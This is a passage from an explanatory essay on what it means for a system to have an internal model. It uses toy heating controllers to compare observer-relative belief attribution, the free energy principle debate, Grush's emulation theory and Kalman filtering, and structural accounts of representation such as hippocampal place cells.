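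They offer no measure of how trivial a model is, and a small change to the four-temperature room shows why one would be useful. Replace the sensor with a timer that switches the heater on and off at alternate steps. The pairs (on, 2) and (off, 3) still follow each other, so the timer gets the same beliefs as the heater with a sensor. But if the room begins at 3 with the heater on, the heater with a sensor overshoots to 4 and then settles into the cycle between 2 and 3, while the timer swings between 3 and 4 for ever. The theorem doesn't distinguish the two because it requires only that regulation succeed from *some* starting point.

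An observer can distinguish the heater with a sensor from the timer by choosing a more lenient goal, in which all four temperatures are acceptable. For the heater with a sensor, the pairs (on, 1), (on, 2), (off, 3) and (off, 4) then form a regulating set, so "on" means "1 or 2" and "off" means "3 or 4". If the heater is off, the next temperature could be 2 or 3, and the sensor reading determines which, so the reading now affects the belief. The timer does not allow this interpretation, because it goes from (on, 1) to (off, 2), which is outside the set. How much of a model the heater has therefore depends partly on the observer's choice of goal.

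### Taking a stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. He considered the stance justified if it predicts better than physics would in practice. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), part of the same line of work as the theorem, replaces this comparison with a test of consistency. (A POMDP is a standard description of a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world.) A system passes if its physical dynamics fit an interpretation in which it updates its beliefs correctly and acts optimally on them.

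According to Virgo and colleagues, the observer must choose where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it. Once the observer has made these choices, they regard the consistency of the interpretation as a matter of fact, so the result is not arbitrary. They appeal to Dennett's idea of "real patterns", regularities that exist whether or not anyone takes the stance that makes use of them. For example, "on means 1 or 2, off means 3 or 4" is not a consistent interpretation of the timer, however charitable the observer is.

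However, many interpretations can pass the test. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) develops a probabilistic version, in which each internal state stands for a probability distribution and has to change by Bayes' rule. One of its examples is a machine that counts the heads and tails it receives as input. An observer can interpret the machine as estimating a coin's bias, having started with every bias equally likely. Under this interpretation, after three heads and one tail, the chance of heads on the next toss is two in three. Another observer can interpret it as deciding between two coins, one that lands heads two times in three and one that does so one time in three. Each head doubles the odds on the first coin and each tail halves them, so if the odds began even, they are now 4 to 1, and the chance of heads on the next toss is 0.6.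 Both interpretations fit every change in the machine's state, despite their different predictions. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor conclude that nobody can choose between such interpretations from the machine's dynamics alone, but leave open whether its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history could settle the matter.

The beliefs can also be false, because whether an interpretation is consistent depends on the machine's own rules and the world it supposedly believes in, not on the real world. Suppose someone moves the sensor in the four-temperature room to an icy window sill, where it always reports "below 3". The heater stays on and the room rises to 4, but the interpretation that the heater "believes" the temperature is 1 or 2 remains consistent. This is an advantage, because a theory of models should allow for mistaken ones.

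Noise causes more trouble. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor show that a machine with finitely many states has a non-trivial Bayesian interpretation only if some changes of state are impossible. If a heater's switch could jump from any position to any other, even once in a million steps, exact Bayesian updating would allow only trivial interpretations. Most real hardware, and any brain, is noisier than that. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor expect similar conditions to exist for approximate inference, which would help, but the 2025 theorem covers only deterministic machines.

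### Being a model and having one

Virgo and colleagues borrow a distinction from Seth and Tsakiris between *being* a model and *having* one. The homomorphic copies that Conant and Ashby had in mind are models, whereas a system has a model if its states encode beliefs about something else. (Since an observer attributes these beliefs, Virgo and colleagues concede that Seth and Tsakiris might describe their agents as only being models.)

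Baltieri and colleagues had already proved that any system without inputs that is a model also has a model. The proof reverses the homomorphism. For the two-state device from the first section, which tracks the day, the reversed map assigns the belief "night or afternoon" to state 0 and "morning or evening" to state 1. When the device flips, the belief changes correctly as the day advances.

This is a case of *Bayesian filtering*, which means maintaining a belief about a changing state as observations come in. It is an unusual case because the observations make no difference. The reversed map can't distinguish morning from evening, so in the world the device supposedly believes in, either may follow night. Even a glimpse of night through the window would leave the next belief at "morning or evening". The beliefs also never overlap, whereas a person might think "morning or afternoon" at one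 moment and "afternoon or evening" at another. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the internal model principle's notion of a model is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view. It leaves out learning from evidence, which is most of what people use beliefs for.

### The dispute over the free energy principle

Much of the interest in such interpretations comes from the *free energy principle*, a mathematical framework developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It describes any system that keeps itself in existence as though it were reducing *variational free energy*, an upper bound on the improbability of its sensory states. Under this description, the system's internal states encode probabilistic beliefs about what lies outside it.

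The framework relies on *Markov blankets*, a concept from statistics. In a network of variables that influence one another, the blanket of one variable is the set of variables that, once known, make all the others uninformative about it. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a house where a burglar or a cat may cause movement, and movement or a power surge may set off an alarm. The blanket of "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. If we know those four, learning that a neighbour has telephoned about the alarm tells us nothing more about whether anything moved.

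Bruineberg and colleagues accuse free energy theorists of mistaking the Markov blanket, a modelling tool, for a part of the world. They trace the mistake to a simulation of drifting particles that Friston published in 2013. Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically, took the eight most densely connected as "internal" and computed their blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones, rather like a cell membrane. But the record left out the other forces between the particles, and a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a different blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues therefore separate *inference with a model*, which scientists do when they study a system, from *inference within a model*, which the system itself would have to do. They don't object to neuroscientists using brain recordings and eye movements to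 work out which model a brain uses, as long as they keep the two kinds of inference apart.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* drew 35 commentaries. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replied that all scientific models are useful fictions, so there is no robust difference between the two kinds of inference. On this view, saying that an organism models its world means that scientists model it most successfully as something that does. *There is no “inference within a model”* rejects this reply, arguing that nobody can develop inference within a model into a workable programme while treating it as a mere instrument. Kiefer and Hohwy defended realism. They argued that scientific theories represent the world through a structural similarity that people can exploit, that organisms' internal models do the same, and that the worry about reification is misplaced. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz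 (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, see a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real. Even *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, which Friston co-wrote and Bruineberg and colleagues criticise, calls the boundaries of a blanket "essentially relative and variable".

In a later reply, *On Bayesian mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) accept much of what the critics find absurd. They agree that the principle covers stones, at least over some timescales, and that it cannot distinguish real cognition from physics that merely looks like cognition. They consider this an advantage, because a principle that applied only to minds would treat minds as exempt from ordinary physics. By "belief" they mean only a probability distribution, not something a person could assert.

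Bruineberg and colleagues' criticism applies less to the 2025 theorem, since Virgo and colleagues say openly that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system. They also distinguish the world that the agent supposedly believes in from the world it is actually in. But this limits what the model can explain. An engineer who says that a heater works *because* it has a good model of the room is citing something about the heater. The belief map can't explain the heater's success in this way, because the observer derives it from a regulating set, and finding one already means finding that the heater works. For future work, Virgo and colleagues suggest ways of reducing the observer's role, such as studying every possible choice of boundary and goal at once, ranking the choices numerically, or treating an organism's survival as its basic goal. The ranking is probably the most promising,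 since it might also show how much a belief map depends on the agent's state, and so distinguish a detective from a doorstop.

### Reading beliefs into A, B and C

All three controllers from the first section have models on this view, provided that the observer picks goals they can meet.

Suppose any temperature from 16 to 24 degrees counts as good for controller A, the on/off switch. In the cycle that A produces when it is 10 degrees outside, the heater is on at six temperatures, from 16.9 to 22.3 degrees, and off at another six, from 17.7 to 23.1. "On" is therefore the belief that the room is at one of the first six temperatures, which gives little information about the current temperature.

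An observer can attribute sharper beliefs to B's running total z. If only 20 degrees is good, the states in which B has settled form a regulating set, and each value of z stands for an outside temperature of 20 - 10z, so 1.5 means 5 degrees. If the walls may also vary, the ambiguity that counted against z as a representation of the weather becomes an ordinary uncertain belief, such as "8 degrees outside, or 10 degrees with leakier walls". But each of these beliefs includes the claim that the room is at 20. When the weather turns cold and the reading drops, the reading contradicts the belief, and the consistency condition stops applying just as B starts to correct itself. On the way to 1.5, z overshoots to 1.65, which the same formula would interpret as a belief that it is 3.5 degrees outside. To cover the correction as well, the observer has to accept a wider range of room temperatures, which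 makes the beliefs vaguer.

C should be the easy case because it has an explicit estimate, m. When it is 10 degrees outside, m stands for the present temperature of the room, as its designer intended. When it is 5 degrees outside, the room settles at about 17 degrees and m settles at just under 20. If the observer counts anything from 16 to 21 as good, C is still a good regulator, and the belief map built from this settled state assigns to an m of nearly 20 the belief that the room is at 17. That belief is true, but C's rule for choosing the heat uses m as if the room were at nearly 20 degrees, which is why the room stays cold. An observer could instead keep the designer's interpretation and say that C is wrong about the room. This is surely the better explanation of what went wrong, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer it.

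## Grush's view: a model is a part that can stand in for the body or the world

In cold weather, controller C's estimate m settles at nearly 20 degrees while the room is at 17. For Rick Grush, the content of m depends on how the rest of the controller uses it. C sets its heat as if m were the room's temperature, so m stands in for that temperature and is wrong about it, even though an observer can interpret m as a true belief that the room is at 17. Grush's emulation theory describes parts that stand in for something in this way. It began as a theory of how people move their arms.

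### From feedback to an emulator

Researchers have long disagreed about how the brain controls quick, aimed movements such as reaching for a cup. Those who favour feedforward control think the brain works out nearly the whole sequence of commands beforehand and uses vision and the feeling of the limb only for fine adjustments at the end. In the purest feedback account, the brain keeps comparing where the arm is with where it should be and reduces the difference, without planning the commands in advance.

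Grush (2002) argues in *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* that neither account fits all the evidence. People who cannot feel or see their arm still get it most of the way to the target, which suggests that feedback does little until the end. But people also correct a movement early, before feedback from the arm could have revealed the error. Feedback from the limb takes at least 200 to 500 milliseconds to have an effect, yet many corrections come within the first 70, according to *Computational Thinkers*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides based on a 1999 paper by the philosopher Andy Clark and Grush.

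A third arrangement explains how this is possible. The controller sends its command to the muscles and an efference copy to an *emulator*, Grush's word for a forward model. The emulator has the same input-output function as the body, or nearly the same, so it produces a signal like the one the body will send later. The controller can act on this mock feedback at once. Grush notes that the arrangement helps only if the signal from the emulator arrives before the one from the body. In the heated room it arrives much earlier, because the thermometer is three steps late and C's equation gives its answer immediately.

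Limbs grow and muscles weaken, so a command that once moved the hand 30 centimetres may later move it only 25. Grush calls such changes *plant drift*. To stay useful, an emulator has to adjust slowly to how the body responds to commands.

### Prediction and correction in the Kalman filter

An emulator that runs entirely on its own is too simple for real bodies, because something unexpected always happens to them. Grush therefore combines it with the Kalman filter, a method for estimating the state of a changing system from imprecise measurements. The system's state is a list of numbers r, which changes according to

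r(t) = V r(t-1) + e(t) + n(t)

V describes how the system changes when left alone, e is the *driving force* (every predictable outside influence), and n is noise (every unpredictable influence). The sensors output O r(t) plus sensor noise, where O describes which aspects of the state they measure.

For the room, r is a single number, the temperature. When it is 10 degrees outside, the room's equation can be rewritten as x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + 1 + u(k), so V is 0.9 and the driving force is 1 + u. Suppose the thermometer is now imprecise instead of late, and measures the temperature directly, so O is 1. The controller's current estimate is 18.0 degrees and it gives the command u = 2. One update then goes as follows.

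The filter predicts the next temperature from the estimate and the command: 0.9 × 18.0 + 1 + 2 = 19.2. The thermometer reads 18.2. The difference between reading and prediction, -1.0, is the *sensory residual*. The room may be colder than predicted, perhaps because someone opened a door, or the thermometer may be reading low. Because either is possible, the filter applies only a fraction of the correction, called the *gain*. With a gain of 0.3, the new estimate is 19.2 - 0.3 × 1.0 = 18.9.

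Grush leaves out how the filter finds the gain. In this simple case, if the prediction's error has variance P and the thermometer's has variance R, the gain is P/(P + R), which is 0.3 when P is 0.3 and R is 0.7. The correction reduces the estimate's error variance to 0.21. The next prediction multiplies that by 0.81, the square of 0.9, and adds the variance from draughts and other unpredicted disturbances. If the added variance is 0.13, P returns to 0.3 and the gain stays the same. If the thermometer's error variance were ten times as large, the gain would settle at about 0.07, and the controller would rely almost entirely on its predictions.

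Setting the gain to 0 or 1 turns the filter into one of the simpler arrangements:

| Gain | New estimate | Next command under C's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.2 | 1.72 |
| 0.3 | 18.9 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 2 (the rule asks for 2.62, more than the heater can give) |

With a gain of 1, the estimate always equals the latest thermometer reading, and the controller is using plain feedback. With a gain of 0, the estimate comes only from the emulator. A single design covers both cases and all gains in between.

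Grush's own example is a ship. Its position depends on where it was before, the engine and rudder, and winds and currents that nobody can fully predict. The navigation team takes bearings on landmarks or stars, but these are never exact. At regular intervals, the team projects the ship's position on a chart from the last estimate and the known speed and heading. It then combines this projection with the new bearings to get a best guess, which is the starting point for the next projection. A good navigator gives more weight to the projection when the water is calm and the bearings are poor, and more to the bearings when they are good and the currents are strong and changeable. Navigators don't calculate a gain, and Grush doesn't expect brains to be optimal either. He wants to keep the filter's division of labour between predicting and correcting.

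### Lookup tables and articulated models

The definition of an emulator does not specify its internal structure. One possibility is a *lookup table*, a large memory of what followed each command in the past, from which the emulator retrieves the closest match. The other is an *articulated model*, which has a separate part for each important variable of the body. For example, one group of neurons might fire faster as the elbow angle increases, and excite another group whose firing corresponds to the arm's angular inertia. The parts then affect one another as the angle and the inertia do in the arm.

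A table could replace C's equation without changing C's behaviour beyond rounding. If it covered temperatures from 10 to 30 degrees and commands from 0 to 2, both in steps of a tenth, it would have 4,221 entries. The entry for a room at 18.0 degrees and a command of 2 would be 19.2 degrees. The controller would get its predictions just as fast.

If the walls begin to leak 0.12 of the temperature difference at each step instead of 0.1, only one number in the equation has to change, but nearly every entry in the table becomes wrong. A builder could also add a term for the outside temperature to the equation, which would let the controller predict the effect of a frost it had never experienced. The table would need stored examples first. Grush assumes for most purposes that the brain's emulators are closer to articulated models, but he treats this as an empirical question.

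Either design can do the control job, so good control alone does not show that the controller has parts arranged like the plant's. Finding that people predict the results of their movements is evidence for an emulator, but it does not show which kind. Grush's definition of emulation requires only that the emulator's inputs and outputs match those of the thing it stands in for, not that the two are alike inside.

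### Running the emulator offline

An emulator can also run while the body is still. The gain must be zero, so that the senses no longer correct the emulator, and something must block the commands from reaching the muscles. The controller's commands then drive only the emulator, which produces mock sensations of a movement the body does not make. Grush holds that this is what imagining a movement is.

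A robot called Murphy, built by Bartlett Mel in the 1980s, worked on this principle. Murphy had an arm with three joints and a camera that projected an image of the arm, the target and any obstacles onto a grid of 64 by 64 units. At first it reached for targets by trial and error, often backing up when a route failed. During this practice, each unit in the grid received the camera's signal, signals from neighbouring units and a copy of the motor command, and learned to predict its own next input. After enough practice, Murphy could disconnect the arm and the camera and send its commands only to the grid. It moved the image of its arm until it found a path that avoided the obstacles, then reconnected the arm and made the movement in one go.

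Murphy had a model of its camera image. No unit corresponded to the elbow, and the same unit might show part of the hand at one moment and an obstacle at the next. Grush contrasts this with an emulator whose variables describe the arm and the surrounding objects, so it can keep track of things that are out of sight. In a commentary printed with Grush's article, Mark Wexler argues that image models like Murphy's will rarely work outside the laboratory. When the head moves sideways, near things shift across the eye more than far ones, so predicting the next image requires the distances of objects as well as the present image and the command. Murphy avoided this problem because its arm moved in a single plane in front of a fixed camera.

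Some evidence suggests that human visual imagery also uses a medium it shares with sight. Martha Farah and colleagues asked a woman to imagine walking towards objects, such as the side of a bus, until they filled her view. After surgeons removed the visual area on one side of her brain, the imagined bus filled her view from further away, as one would expect if she were now projecting it onto a smaller screen. The study had only one patient, and its result supports a shared medium more than the idea that motor commands drive the image.

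### Why commands alone do not make an image

Neuroscientists had a simpler explanation of motor imagery, which Grush calls the *simulation theory*: imagining a movement is activity in the brain's motor areas while they are disconnected from the muscles. Much evidence fits this theory, including findings that many motor areas are active when people imagine moving and that imagined actions take about as long as real ones. But the emulation theory predicts the same findings, because it too requires the motor areas to issue commands. Only the emulation theory also requires something to receive those commands. Grush compares it to a pilot in a flight simulator, whose hand movements change the instrument readings and the view. Under the simulation theory, the pilot would sit in an empty room, move her hands and feet, and somehow see the runway approach.

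Grush argues that a motor plan and a sensation are different things. A plan specifies muscle tensions or joint angles over time. The feeling of a moving arm comes from receptors that measure certain effects of the movement, and there is no reason to expect their signals to have the same format as the plan, or even the same number of variables. Only the body or an emulator of the body could turn the plan into the sensation. The point is clearer in visual imagery. People who imagine turning a "d" and people who imagine turning a "b" presumably use the same command but get different images, so neither image can consist of the command alone.

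Grush also appeals to phantom limbs, which many people continue to feel after an amputation. Some patients can move their phantoms at will and others cannot. Those who cannot have often had a period of paralysis in the limb before losing it. During that period, feedback from the limb showed no movement whatever command the brain sent, so the emulator adjusted until it gave the same unchanging signal for every command. Patients who suddenly lost a healthy limb had no feedback from it after the amputation, which is different from feedback showing that the limb had stayed still. Their emulators therefore kept responding as before.

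Patients with paralysed phantom limbs seem able to form the plan to move, since they know which movement is failing to happen. If imagery were only the plan, they should feel the movement. Grush adds that being unable to form a plan doesn't feel like paralysis. People cannot move their hair or a chair across the room by willing it, but neither feels paralysed. The feeling of paralysis requires both a plan and a signal that doesn't match it.

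This illustrates the difference between the theories well, but is weak evidence for either. The pattern in the patients comes from a personal communication by the neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran, and Grush acknowledges that in other cases of paralysis the emulator seems not to adapt. In a commentary, Barbara Tomasino and colleagues cite a man born without one hand who could imagine moving both, although he could never have learned from feedback what moving the missing one felt like. Either some emulators do not depend on experience of the limb, or he imagined the movement by other means.

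Other commentators attacked the premise that plans and sensations have different formats. Opher Donchin and Amir Raz point to evidence that the brain plans reaching in visual coordinates. Ricarda Schubotz and Yves von Cramon suggest that plans consist of expected sensory effects, so plans and sensations share a code and need no translation. Grush finds this position plausible but thinks it conflicts with the case of paralysed phantom limbs, whose owners expect to feel movement but don't. Mental rotation is a further difficulty. A person who imagines turning an unfamiliar shape to find out how it will look cannot start from a plan that already contains the answer. An emulator still has to work out the answer, whatever code it uses.

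Norihiro Sadato and Eiichi Naito describe an experiment that provides better evidence. Vibrating a tendon in the wrist at 83 cycles per second makes people feel that the hand is bending, though it stays still. The illusory movement felt larger when they also imagined bending the hand in that direction, and smaller when they imagined the opposite movement. Imagining a movement changed a sensation that involved no movement and no command to move. This is expected if imagery produces signals like those from the limb, and harder to explain if imagery is only a motor plan.

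### What makes an emulator a representation

Grush proposed a criterion in 1997, quoted in the University of Edinburgh slides, that links a theory of how brains control arms to a theory of representation. Under this criterion, cognitive agents are those that can couple either to the real environment or to a model of it, and can use the model to reason about what would happen if they acted. Clark and Grush developed the idea in 1999 as *minimal robust representationalism*. It is minimal because it doesn't require anything like sentences in the head. The inner states may be continuous quantities, and may belong to circuits that evolved for moving the body. It is robust because the system must be able to use these states *in place of* their targets, which takes more than covariation between the two.

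A state fails this test if its target constantly drives it, as the room drives the position of A's switch. The switch carries information about the room, but it is only a link in the causal chain from the room to the heater. The controller never uses it in the room's absence, so calling it a stand-in for the room adds nothing.

An emulator that only runs slightly ahead of the arm and supplies mock feedback during each movement, with no means of disconnecting it, falls awkwardly between the switch and Murphy's grid. According to the University of Edinburgh slides, this might be a representation, but the interesting boundary is offline use, which makes planning and imagination possible. That boundary seems too strict a test of whether something is a model. The controller already uses the emulator's signal in place of real feedback for a few hundred milliseconds, and planning requires the same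 kind of substitution for longer. The Kalman filter makes it even harder to draw a sharp line, because its gain, which sets how much the senses constrain the estimate, can take any value from 0 to 1 depending on conditions. The criterion works better if it is about what the part could do with the gain at zero, whether or not the gain ever reaches zero.

Describing an emulator as a representation is useful, even though it is also a physical system connected to others. The University of Edinburgh slides illustrate this with a simulated circuit in which one unit tracks the angle of the elbow. Knowing that the unit stands for this angle explains why it has the connections it has. It also identifies which other circuits could do the same job, including ones that spread the angle over many units or store it in a lookup table. A description of the circuit's dynamics alone would not group these circuits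 together.

In his 2004 reply to his critics, Grush argues that something is a representation if and only if a system uses it to stand for something else. The brain's motor areas use an emulator of the body this way because they drive it with the same kinds of commands they use to drive the body. The theory therefore differs from the view that models depend on an observer. Grush denies that his own mental states mean what they do because someone interprets them, and he would say the same of a person scientists had assembled in a laboratory, who would have no evolutionary history.

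The stand-in can also be outside the head, since Grush calls the skull "metaphysically inert". Hongbin Wang and Yingrui Yang had objected that people solve many problems using information in their surroundings, without emulating anything. Grush replies that something can help solve a problem without representing anything. An orange sticker on the right button of an answering machine helps by being easy to see, but it doesn't stand for anything in his sense. He does count a second chessboard as a stand-in for the first when a player uses it to try out moves without disturbing the game.

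Georgi Stojanov and Mark Bickhard raised a deeper problem. A representation can be true or false, and it is not obvious how control machinery could be either. Grush says that use needs no prior notion of meaning and can be understood as "dynamical coupling or whatever". That alone is too loose, since the heater's casing is also dynamically coupled to the controller. The emulation theory has a stricter test. An emulator accepts the same commands as the plant and returns a signal that the controller can use in the same way, so an engineer could replace the plant with the emulator without changing the controller. The casing could not replace the plant in this way. On this theory, the system also has a sign of its own mistakes, which Stojanov and Bickhard wanted. In cold weather C's estimates stay more than two degrees above the thermometer's readings, and this residual never disappears, although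 C does too little with it.

### How detailed an emulator has to be

Barbara Webb, who studies insects and robots, asked in her commentary how crude an emulator can become before it stops being a model. When a fly turns, it needs to distinguish the visual motion caused by its own turn from motion caused by a gust of wind. To predict the first exactly, it would have to model its muscles, its wings, the turning of its body and the response of its eyes, which depends on the contrast in the scene ahead. This seems too much for a fly's brain, and a signal proportional to the strength of the turn might be good enough. Locusts use a still simpler method, suppressing their visual signals during rapid shifts of gaze. Webb thinks that nobody should call this an internal model, even though it is in a crude sense a prediction of the blur.

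The robot builder Lynn Stein gave a different answer when she corrected Grush's account of her work. Maja Mataric's robot Toto wandered the corridors of a laboratory and stored rough descriptions such as "corridor" or "wall on the left", which were enough for it to find its way back. Stein's version, MetaToto, could also go to places it had only been told about. It ran its ordinary control system on imaginary readings for its twelve sonar sensors, which gave it memories of places it had never visited. The imaginary readings were much more detailed than the memories. Stein concluded that emulators can vary in detail, as long as they have the features that matter for the behaviour they support.

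Stein's standard is reasonable for navigation, but it would also count the locust's suppression signal as a model, because a single on-off signal contains everything that matters for ignoring blur. Offline use separates the cases better, because a locust would gain nothing from running its suppression signal while its eyes were still, whereas MetaToto gained a map. Webb mentions offline planning as a possible dividing line, but warns that it would not neatly exclude small brains, since jumping spiders appear to plan routes.

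Francisco Calvo Garzón argues that whether Grush's theory is about representation at all depends on how an emulator works. If "representation" means only that sensory inputs become neural outputs, he says, the word adds nothing to a description of the forces involved. He also sees a dilemma, because a single kind of mechanism seems unable to handle both the continuous changes of a moving body and the jumps thought can make from one content to another. Grush replies that the dilemma arises only if the brain has just one kind of emulator. He says it may have many, some articulated and others not, in different places and for different purposes.

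Valeri Goussev accepted that the brain should implement a Kalman filter where its task is filtering, but thought the filter too limited to explain even the basics of how the brain processes data. The filter is linear, but much of the brain's processing is not. Even subtraction, which is needed to compute the residual, is hard to perform with trains of nerve impulses because their rates are never negative. Recognising a pattern or detecting a signal is also a different mathematical problem from the one the filter solves. Grush largely agrees. He used the Kalman filter as an illustration that he could describe precisely, and the Smith predictor would be another instance of the same framework.

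These replies save the theory by loosening it, but they also make the evidence from movement harder to extend to imagery and perception. The best evidence for emulators came from research on movement, including a 1995 study by Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan of how people misjudge the position of an unseen hand, and later work on pole balancing. Grush hoped to extend that support by showing that the same machinery handles movement, imagery and perception. But Donchin and Raz point out that these jobs have different requirements. An emulator that guides an arm has to be fast but can be rough, perhaps a simple linear approximation without articulated parts. One that produces imagery has to be accurate but doesn't need to be faster than the body. If the brain has separate emulators for the two, evidence for the first is only weak support for the second.

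### Emulators in A, B and C

A has no emulator. No copy of its command goes anywhere but to the heater, and its switch does nothing useful without a reading.

B's running total z never predicts the room's temperature, so B cannot use it to find out what a command would do. But z settles at a value that corresponds to an outside temperature of 20 - 10z, and we can rewrite B in terms of that quantity, w*, without changing its behaviour. At each step B then lowers w* by a tenth of the error, 20 minus the reading, and sets u = 0.1(20 - w*). The controller with the outdoor thermometer sets u by the same rule, but uses the thermometer's reading instead of w*. B can therefore fairly be said to contain a stand-in for the outdoor thermometer it lacks, and the stand-in holds its value when the indoor thermometer is unplugged. B still doesn't contain an emulator as Grush defines one, because an emulator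 models something that the controller acts on, and the heater does not affect the outside temperature.

C has such a model. It updates m by putting a copy of each command through the room's equation, and the result stands in for a reading that will not arrive for three steps. The estimate m also kept changing sensibly after someone unplugged the thermometer, though the heater was still running. If someone disconnected the heater too, C could simulate the whole cooling from 20 degrees to 16 in advance, and its estimates would show that this takes five steps. But C cannot disconnect itself and has no part that could compare one plan with another. So it contains a model that an agent could think with, but is not such an agent by the 1997 standard.

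On Grush's view, the verdict would be the same if the 4,221-entry table replaced C's equation. The table would take the same commands, stand in for the same room and work just as well with the thermometer unplugged, although its entries don't affect one another the way heat, walls and weather do.

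## The view that a model is a structure whose resemblance to the world does the work

On Grush's view, C's equation and the table of 4,221 stored predictions are equally good stand-ins for the room, because both give the same predictions. Defenders of *structural representation*, however, think a model is a set of internal states whose relations to one another match relations in the world, as distances on a street map match distances in the town. They also think this match must be the reason the system succeeds.

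### Ramsey's job description challenge

Cognitive scientists often say that a state of a brain or a computer represents something. William Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, asks them to say what the state does that makes it a representation, and calls this the *job description challenge*. A biologist who claims to have found a pump in an organism, but explains that it works by absorbing a chemical, has described a sponge. Someone who says that a brain state represents cold, but explains only that cold triggers it and that it triggers shivering, makes a similar mistake, because they have described only a link in a causal chain. If that were enough to make something a representation, representations would be everywhere.

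The challenge is about what a representation does, not what it refers to. A compass needle refers to magnetic north because north determines where the needle points, but someone could know this without knowing what a compass is for. A compass does its job when a traveller reads it to find the way. A brain has no such reader inside it, so a theory of internal representation has to explain how a state can do a similar job without one.

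Ramsey argues in *The receptor notion and its problems* (2007) that detectors fail the challenge, although neuroscientists and researchers who model the mind with neural networks often treat them as representations. *Representation Re-construed* discusses one of his counterexamples, the firing pin of a gun. Pulling the trigger reliably moves the pin, and the pin sets off the cartridge, but nobody would say that the pin represents the trigger. A thermostat's switch sits between the room and the heater in the same way.

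Ramsey thinks map-like structures do better. His example, which Gładziejewski (2015) retells in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, is a self-driving car from the philosopher Robert Cummins. The car has to get through an S-shaped track without hitting the walls. It contains an S-shaped groove, and as the car moves forward, a rudder slides along the groove and turns the front wheels. Nobody reads the groove, but the car gets through because the groove has the same shape as the track, and an explanation of the car's success has to include that match.

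Ramsey admits that the challenge provides no exact test. He doubts that anyone can define representation, and he thinks it takes judgement to decide whether a state does a recognisably representational job. His successors have tried to make the idea of a useful match more precise.

### Why a match is not enough

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a formal definition. Let the v's be internal states, which philosophers call *vehicles*, and let V be a relation between them. Let the x's be things in the world, and H a relation between those. There is a *structural correspondence* between V and H if some function f maps the v's onto the x's so that, for every i and j,

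V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

On a map, f takes each dot to a town. V might be "within 5 cm of" and H "within 5 km of".

The definition is easy to satisfy because it doesn't restrict V. We can choose any things in the world and any relation H between them, and pair the things off with the same number of internal states however we like. If we then define V as the relation that holds between two states exactly when H holds between their partners, the condition is true by construction. Shea points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded in this sense to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before the Survey of India mapped them.

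Vervet monkeys, a less fanciful example, have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes. We can define a relation V that holds between the eagle call and the leopard call, between the leopard call and the snake call, and between the eagle call and the snake call. V corresponds perfectly to "higher than". But a monkey that hears a call reacts to it without comparing it with the others, so this correspondence doesn't help the monkey escape.

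The usual remedy is to count only correspondences that the system exploits. This requires an account of what the system is supposed to achieve, and Shea provides one with the notion of a *task function*. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly, from a range of starting points and despite disturbances. In addition, either natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to the organism's survival must have stabilised the outcome in the past, or someone must have designed the system to produce it. Future benefits don't count because they cannot explain why the system behaves as it does. Keeping the room at 20 degrees is a task function of all three heating controllers by design, although A performs it badly.

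A structural correspondence is *exploitable* if processing inside the system is systematically sensitive to V, and H matters to the system's task functions. Systematic sensitivity means that the same relation has the same kind of effect wherever it holds. The system *exploits* the correspondence if the correspondence directly helps explain how the system performs its task. The Survey's maps met both conditions for exploitability, since their users could see distances on paper, and these corresponded to distances on the ground that the colonial government cared about. The pebbles' correspondence isn't exploitable, because nobody is sensitive to the contrived relation between them.

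Shea also requires V to exist independently of how the rest of the system reacts to the vehicles. Otherwise a device that looked up a separate response to each symbol would count as exploiting a structure, because an observer could always define a relation between the symbols based on how similar the responses to them are.

Shea accepts detectors as representations more readily than Ramsey does. He treats correlation, like resemblance, as a relation that a system can exploit, so a vervet's eagle call can represent eagles without belonging to any structure that represents relations between predators.

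### The map in the rat's hippocampus

The standard biological example is a group of neurons in the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each neuron, called a *place cell*, fires when the rat is in a particular place. Together the cells show very accurately where the rat is, but this alone does not make them a map. A rat could use one place cell as a detector, for example to learn to pull a lever in one corner, without using any relation between cells. The arrangement of the cells in the brain also does not match the arrangement of the places.

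The relation that matters is *co-activation*, the tendency of one cell's firing to set off another's. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other, probably because they fire in turn as the rat explores. When the rat is resting or about to set off, the cells can fire in sequences that correspond to routes, including the route it is about to take. Shea supposes that the rat compares these sequences and follows the shortest. If so, it finds a short way to the food because co-activation between cells matches closeness between places.

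Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, explain this "because" using the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. On that account, X causes Y if, in some background circumstances, an intervention that changed X alone would change Y. Here X is how closely the map matches the maze, and Y is the degree of success, such as how often the rat finds food. The match causes success if raising or lowering the degree of match would raise or lower the degree of success.

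They expect a closer match to increase success only within a range. Beyond some point it could reduce success, because a map that included every detail would take too long to use, and one that fitted past experience too closely would predict new cases badly.

One imagined test puts a rat in a maze it knows and distorts the co-activation between its place cells by a chosen amount. The rat's performance should fall in proportion to the distortion. But this result alone would not show that the match between the co-activation pattern and the maze matters, because success might depend only on the state of the cells, which the experimenter might have damaged.

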